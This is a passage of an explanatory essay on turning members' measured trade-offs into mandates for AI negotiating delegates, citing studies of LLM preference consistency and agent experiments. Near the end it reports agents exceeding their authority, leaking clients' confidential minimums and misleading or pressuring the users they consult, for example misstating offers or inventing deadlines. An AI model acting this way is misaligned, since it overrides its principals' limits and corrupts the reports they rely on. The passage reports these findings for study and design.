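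Some simulated values have come closer to human ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which a model's WTP for storage and memory was 64 to 90 per cent of the human figures, so the exchange rate between the two would be off by at most about 40 per cent. Simulated choices may also be useful alongside real ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a method that pools real and simulated choices. It made estimates 25 to 80 per cent more efficient in two conjoint studies, so a survey could reach the same precision with fewer people. The survey would still need some real respondents, because without them nobody can tell whether the simulated values are close to human ones or as far off as the hotel values.

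### Whether a model's valuations fit together

If a delegate relies on a model's numbers, they must at least be consistent with one another. Otherwise a broker could lead it through a series of trades that ends where it began, as with the delegate that had both a price list and a ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (July 2026) tested for this consistency. They gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

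One kind of question was about a single item without a price, and the person gave the most they would pay for it. The other kind was about two items with prices, and the person said how much the second price would have to change for them to be indifferent between the two offers. The answer is positive if they prefer the second offer at its current price, since that price would have to rise to make them indifferent, and negative if they prefer the first.

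Let U(x) be the dollar value of item x to the person. If offer a is item x at price p, and offer b is item y at price q, the answer to the direct comparison should be:

D(a, b) = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

This equation leads to two checks. In the path check, a direct comparison of two offers should equal the sum of the steps between them: D(a, c) = D(a, b) + D(b, c). If a model answers that flight B is $60 better than flight A and flight C is $70 better than B, it should also answer that C is $130 better than A.

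The difference check tests whether a direct comparison of two offers equals the difference between their separate valuations, after subtracting the prices. Suppose a model, given a description of the woman beside the wooded plot, predicts that she would pay at most $20 to save a tree and $60 for one more cheap flat. An offer to save the tree for $10 would leave her $10 better off, and an offer to add the flat for $40 would leave her $20 better off. The flat is the better offer by $10, so in a direct comparison the model should predict that the flat's price could rise by $10 before she stopped preferring it.

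If the model instead answers that the flat's price would have to fall by $5, the two results are $15 apart, which is 60 per cent of the average price of the offers. They also favour different offers and imply different exchange rates. The separate valuations make a flat worth three trees, but if a tree is worth $20, the direct comparison makes a flat worth $45, or 2.25 trees.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to average out most of the random variation. They also found the set of values that best fit all the answers about one kind of item under one description, and measured the typical error that remained. The table gives this error as a percentage of the listed prices and shows how often each check failed by more than chance would explain.

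| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Failed path check | Failed difference check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% |
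| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% |

No model's answers fitted a single set of values. Qwen had the largest hotel errors but failed the checks least often, probably because its answers varied more between attempts, which makes a real gap harder to detect. The errors for flights and apartments are small compared with the threefold differences that arbitrary numbers produced among business students. The hotel errors are much larger, but that part of the test used only three rooms, rated from half a star to five stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000, so some offers were very odd, such as a half-star room for $1,000.

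Small errors can still change a decision. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of the difference checks, depending on the model, the separate valuations and the direct comparison clearly favoured different offers.

Errors also tended to grow when the researchers split a change into more steps. In a small test with four such changes, going from two steps to 16 raised the average gap between the direct comparison and the sum of the steps from 5.7 to 17.1 per cent of the price for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8.3 to 36.2 per cent for GPT-OSS. In a negotiation that proceeds by small concessions, a delegate that asks a model to value each concession and adds up the answers could therefore accept a deal that the same model would reject as a whole.

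Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so these results don't show that models are less consistent than people. The equations also assume that a dollar matters equally no matter how much the person has already spent, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

A model could pass both checks without giving the person's own numbers. If it answered $60 for a flat and $20 for a tree on behalf of everyone in town, its answers would be consistent but wrong for anyone whose rate was not three trees per flat. One description in the study said a traveller was "willing to pay somewhat more for a shorter flight", which could mean $20 an hour or $200. Any exact figure has to come from the model's assumptions about what such people usually want. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves, so there was no real traveller to ask.

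### Checking a model against the person's own answers

A language model is safest to use where members' own answers will expose its mistakes. It can suggest attributes, draft questions and supply the rough coefficients that design software needs before a pilot survey. It can also give a starting estimate for a new member, as long as a few of her own choices can override it. Simulated respondents can help find faults in a questionnaire before anyone fills it in, but the charity shouldn't put exchange rates estimated from their answers into a delegate's instructions.

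Before letting a model's predictions replace any questions, the charity should test them on answers that weren't given to the model. Suppose 100 members each make 20 choices between two plans. The model is given ten choices from each member and predicts the other ten, and the members repeat those ten a month later. If always picking the more popular plan gets 700 of the 1,000 hidden answers right and the model gets 720, the information about individual members has added only 20 correct answers. If the members' repeated answers match their earlier ones 850 times, asking them again gets 150 more right than picking the popular plan.

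The charity should also check which answers the model gets wrong. In this example, 300 answers went against the majority. If the model got only 60 of those right, it would mostly mispredict members with unusual values, and a delegate would treat them like everyone else. The charity can also swap the predictions between members at random. If the score barely falls, the model is making little use of the information it has about each person.

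The comparison should include an ordinary choice model fitted to the same ten visible answers, because a simple linear model did at least as well as three language models in the heart-transplant study. The hidden choices should include close trades, such as 200, 250 and 300 hectares for 100 children, because a model can score well on easy choices and still get the exchange rate wrong.

A good average score is only weak evidence that the model predicts any one member's answers well. If it gets seven of a member's ten hidden answers right, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy for her could be little better than a coin toss. When a deal depends on a prediction she has never confirmed, the delegate should ask her about it.

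## Turning measured trade-offs into instructions for an AI delegate

Suppose the charity's surveys and retests consistently show that members would give up 250 hectares of forest to vaccinate 100 more children. A delegate negotiating with only this rate couldn't tell whether it applies when giving up vaccinations to gain forest, whether it holds for a deal much larger than any in the surveys, or how to respond to an offer only slightly better than the rate. The charity has to settle these points in a mandate, which specifies the deals the delegate may accept, must refuse or must refer back to members.

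### What a mandate should contain

The mandate should give separate terms for giving up forest and for giving up vaccinations, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The instruction should also give a range instead of a single rate. A delegate told only "250 hectares" would accept losing 249 hectares per 100 children but refuse to lose 251, although no survey is precise enough to distinguish the two. In the earlier wording test, the range was 90 to 310 hectares.

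The range applies only to the quantities in the survey, so the mandate needs a limit on the total quantity across all deals. If the charity instead limited each deal to 1,500 hectares, the delegate could give up 4,500 hectares to three partners without breaking an instruction.

Because members change their minds, the mandate also needs an expiry date. The charity could set the date by checking how long members' answers stay the same in retests. The mandate should list events that would end it early, such as a measles outbreak or a forest fire.

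When the delegate refers an offer back, it needs instructions on who will answer, how long to wait and what to do if nobody replies. A charity with many members could let its board or a random panel of members decide on these offers. On a panel of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 wouldn't show which side most members were on.

Some members may refuse to give up certain things, whatever they are offered in return. If the charity decides to respect such a refusal, it should list those things in the mandate, because a delegate given only exchange rates will treat everything as tradable.

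The charity should also explain its members' reasons in words. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, note that ratings and clicks record what people chose but not why. On data from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, they predicted people's choices best by combining these records with written text. If the delegate is told that members value the forest mainly for its owls, it has a reason to refer back an offer for the valley where the owls nest, even if the valley is small.

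### Working out when to accept, refuse or ask

A partner organisation offers to vaccinate 1,000 more children if the charity gives up 1,500 hectares of forest. At the rate from the choice experiment, the forest is worth:

(1,500 ÷ 250) × 100 = 600 vaccinations

The offer exceeds this by 400, so the deal looks good. But the charity would be losing forest it already protects. If losses weigh 3.28 times as much as gains, the average ratio of compensation to payment in Tunçel and Hammitt's review, the forest is worth:

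600 × 3.28 = 1,968 vaccinations

If members require at least 1,968 vaccinations, the offer of 1,000 is 968 too low and the deal looks bad. The charity doesn't know whether 600 or 1,968 better describes its members' minimum, so the delegate should refuse fewer than 600 vaccinations, accept 1,968 or more, and ask the charity about anything in between, including this offer.

The ratio of 3.28 is only an illustration. It averages many kinds of goods, and the average for environmental goods, 6.23, would raise the upper threshold to 3,738. The ratio also compares amounts of money, so it may partly reflect reluctance to spend, which doesn't arise when people trade forest for vaccinations. If reluctance to spend and reluctance to give up the good contributed equally, the forest would count only √3.28, or about 1.8, times as much, and the upper threshold would fall to 1,087. In the mug experiments,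 however, most of the gap came from reluctance to give up the mug.

The charity could ask members about the loss itself instead of borrowing a ratio. It could tell them how much forest it protects now and ask whether they would give up 1,500 hectares of it to vaccinate a stated number of children, varying the number at random between 400 and 4,000.

Trades in the other direction need their own thresholds. If a partner offered forest in return for 600 fewer vaccinations, then by the same reasoning the delegate should refuse offers below 1,500 hectares, accept offers of 4,920 or more, and ask about anything in between.

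The rate of 250 hectares came from packages with 200 to 500 hectares of forest. Each hectare may be worth less to members than the rate implies if the charity already protects many thousands, or more if the deal would take most of the forest the charity has left. The table shows how a scope error in either direction, or a different result in a retest, would change the thresholds.

| What the charity learns | Refuse below | Accept from | Offer of 1,000 |
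|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 600 | 1,968 | Ask |
| Each hectare is worth half as much at this scale | 300 | 984 | Accept |
| Each hectare is worth twice as much at this scale | 1,200 | 3,936 | Refuse |
| A retest gives 200 hectares per 100 children | 750 | 2,460 | Ask |

A scope error could therefore lead the delegate to wrongly accept or refuse a deal without asking anyone first, so the limit on quantity is as important as the rate.

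The retest in the table doesn't change the delegate's response to this offer, but it would change its response to others. With the new thresholds, the delegate would refuse an offer of 700 vaccinations and ask about an offer of 2,000. If members have changed their minds, the charity should use the new thresholds. If it can't tell whether they have, it could keep the lower of the two refusal thresholds and the higher of the two acceptance thresholds, so that the delegate asks about anything from 600 to 2,460.

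A delegate that allows for every doubt in this way soon becomes useless. If it used the full range of 90 to 310 hectares per 100 children, and again counted losses 3.28 times as much, it would have to ask about every offer between roughly 480 and 5,470 vaccinations.

The charity can narrow the range by comparing the cost of asking with the benefit. Suppose the forest is equally likely to be worth 600 or 1,968 vaccinations to members, and asking them would reveal which. Accepting the offer of 1,000 without asking would gain 400 or lose 968, an average loss of 284. Refusing would gain nothing. Asking first would gain 400 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 200.

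Asking about an offer of 650 would gain an average of only 25. If each referral used staff time that could have paid for 50 vaccinations, the delegate should refuse that offer without asking, and asking would be worthwhile only for offers between 700 and 1,868.

### What happened when agents could not ask

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained in an office chat system without checking any deals with the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods.

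One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had correctly guessed what kind he liked but didn't know he had one, and a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. A charity's delegate could make the same mistake if it knew that members valued forest but not how much forest they already protected.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which nobody exchanged anything. In two of these, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same one for $38. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

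People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people represented by Opus. Haiku represented 28 people in one of the two mixed markets and Opus represented them in the other, and 11 of them preferred Haiku's results. These samples are too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

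The experiment shows that agents can complete real trades using prices that people state in a short interview. It is much weaker evidence that the stated prices were right. Anthropic doesn't report comparing them with prices from a second interview or another method, and the satisfaction ratings can't replace that check because people gave similar ratings to better and worse deals. The participants were also volunteers. Most of the goods were ordinary possessions with familiar prices, whereas a charity member valuing a hectare of forest has no familiar price to go by.

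A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested more directly what agents had learned about people. Employees each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The agent put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as the person, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about the participants. An exchange rate requires more information than a ranking, so the charity's delegate would probably learn even less from a five-minute chat about how to trade forest against vaccinations.

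### Whether agents follow a mandate

A mandate only helps if the delegate follows it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test whether AI agents do. The benchmark contains 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and used goods. Like the charity's mandate, each one sets a minimum that the agent must never go below and a higher amount that it may accept without asking. The agent must ask about offers in between. In 30 per cent of situations, the simulated client raises the minimum partway through. In 10 per cent of negotiations, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

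To succeed, an agent had to reach the right outcome without accepting too little, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while the 17 language models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. Reaching a deal was a poor sign of success, since 48 per cent of the models' agreements involved at least one breach.

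Agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Of the agreements reached after the client raised the minimum, 13 per cent met only the old one. A charity that changes its mandate during a negotiation therefore can't assume that its delegate will apply the new terms.

Models revealed the client's minimum in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, much more often than they went below it. Revealing it hurt the client because the other side was a program that then offered exactly the minimum. Liu measured each deal on a scale where 0 was the minimum and 1 was the best result available. The rule-following program averaged 0.70, and adding one sentence that revealed the minimum reduced its average to zero. If the charity's minimum were 600 vaccinations and the partner could offer up to 1,600, the same fall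 would be from 1,300 vaccinations to 600.

Liu excluded the leading commercial models and let the others reason little or not at all before answering, so stronger delegates may do much better. The other side was also harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit the other party's minimum after learning it. But the test was easier than the charity's task in one respect, because the simulated clients always knew their minimum and answered consistently when asked.

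The charity shouldn't rely on a language model to enforce the thresholds. In a test with one model, Liu found that a separate software check prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements. It didn't prevent the model from revealing the minimum, because it didn't check the messages. The charity could store the thresholds only in the checking software, which would signal the model to accept, refuse or ask. The model then couldn't reveal the numbers, although a partner might work them out by making many offers.

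### How much control people should keep

Asking people more often isn't always better. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. In one game, an AI adviser suggested moves that players could change. In another, an AI coach commented on moves players had drafted. In the third, players could hand a turn to an AI delegate but couldn't veto what it did. The same language model played all three roles, and players could always act without it.

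When asked which they would use again, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted none of them. But groups gained the most when they had access to the delegate. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 54 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, compared with one point for the adviser and three for the coach. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak, because the advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

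Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the AI's advice. When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. After coaching, players changed only 31 per cent of their draft proposals. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to reply.

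The researchers had told players what each chip was worth, so a player who overrode a profitable suggestion lost money by definition. A charity member who overrides her delegate may instead be correcting a bad estimate of her values. The experiment can't show how often such corrections would improve a deal.

Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate make a deal unless the user vetoes it within a set time. If nobody responds, the deal goes ahead, whereas it would not if the delegate had to ask for approval. The charity could use a veto window for small deals that it could later reverse, and require approval before the delegate gives up forest that loggers would cut down.

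Contact with a user can also change how an agent behaves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had a full written description of a user's preferences with agents that had to ask a simulated user. Across 11,200 negotiations, the agents that had to ask earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain disappeared when the user replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you".

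Most of the gain from consulting a user came in games about a price or a share of money. Consulting made no significant difference in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods that the players valued differently. A trade of forest for vaccinations is more like those two games, so the charity shouldn't expect its delegate to get much better terms just by consulting it.

In 14.3 per cent of games, agents also misled or pressured the users they were consulting. For example, an agent might report an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48, or invent a deadline. If the charity's delegate did this, members could reject a good deal or approve a bad one. The charity should show members the partner's own offer, along with the forest they would lose, the forest that would remain and any real deadline.

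### The case for bargaining by AI agents

Some writers hope AI agents will let people settle many conflicts they now leave to governments or never resolve. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbours could make a private deal that left both better off. In practice, it is expensive to find everyone affected, learn what they want and enforce an agreement. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. For instance, a delivery lorry's agent could pay the residents of a street for the right to drive through, or choose another route if they asked for too much. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

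Another of Krier's examples resembles the case of the woman beside the wooded plot. A developer who wanted to build in a neighbourhood would have to find a price that every homeowner would accept. If the developer couldn't afford it, the building wouldn't go ahead. The residents' agents would need to know how much compensation each resident would require, and this kind of value is the hardest to measure with surveys.

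Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and finding out what people want. But they expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are hard to compare, and consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. The charity would face congestion if hundreds of partners sent offers that its delegate had to refer back. It could limit the number of offers by requiring a small deposit with each one.

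Easy bargaining doesn't determine who should pay whom. Krier accepts that people must first decide whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to pollute, and would leave that decision to existing law and democratic politics. He also leaves open whether agents should correct for people's tendency to demand more for what they already have. This choice could determine whether the offer of 1,000 vaccinations is accepted, so the charity should make it itself and record it in the mandate.

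A resident could also block a project by demanding an absurd price. Krier suggests that residents privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these minimums into one offer to the developer. Krier argues that exaggerating would be pointless, because everyone would get the same price and a high figure might lose the deal. But if the price has to satisfy every resident, the one with the highest minimum sets it and could still gain by exaggerating.

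A reader of Krier's essay objected that some of the effort of bargaining is useful because it shows how much people care. A good survey could measure that without the effort, but if agents can make demands effortlessly, the charity will find it harder to tell strong feelings from bluffing.

People with better agents may also gain at others' expense. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets run by agents could worsen inequality and put the wider economy at risk. Krier expects agents to become cheap and proposes public funding for those who can't afford one. This would help only if the free agents were about as good as the paid ones. In Project Deal, everyone had an agent, but people with the weaker model still got worse prices.

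Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether people harmed by the combined effects of many agents' deals could reach anyone with the power to remedy the harm. A mandate can't solve that problem for a whole market, but the charity can at least name someone to handle complaints who has the authority to suspend the delegate.

### Whether precise numbers give false confidence

Survey answers can change with the wording, the method and the day, but putting them into a mandate can make them look settled. The threshold of 1,968 vaccinations looks exact, although it rests on an average for unrelated goods. A delegate could apply it to many deals before anyone noticed a mistake, whereas a human negotiator might feel uneasy about one and ask.

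But the delegate will apply some exchange rate whether or not the charity writes one down. If the charity tells it to "balance forest and vaccination sensibly", the language model will choose the rate, perhaps as badly as in the hotel experiment, and members won't know what it is. A written rate may be wrong too, but members can see it and object.

A range answers part of the objection, because the delegate must ask whenever the survey leaves real doubt. But the ends of the range are also uncertain, and someone has to choose how wide to make it. The charity should round the upper threshold to 2,000 and record where both thresholds came from, so that nobody mistakes a borrowed ratio for something members said.

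The charity can then use members' decisions to correct the thresholds. Suppose the delegate refers back 40 offers of between 1,400 and 1,968 vaccinations for 1,500 hectares, and members accept 38 of them. The upper threshold is probably too high, and the charity could lower it to 1,400. If members accept only half, the delegate should keep referring these offers back. It should also occasionally refer back an offer it would normally accept or refuse alone, because otherwise the charity would never discover that the range was too narrow.
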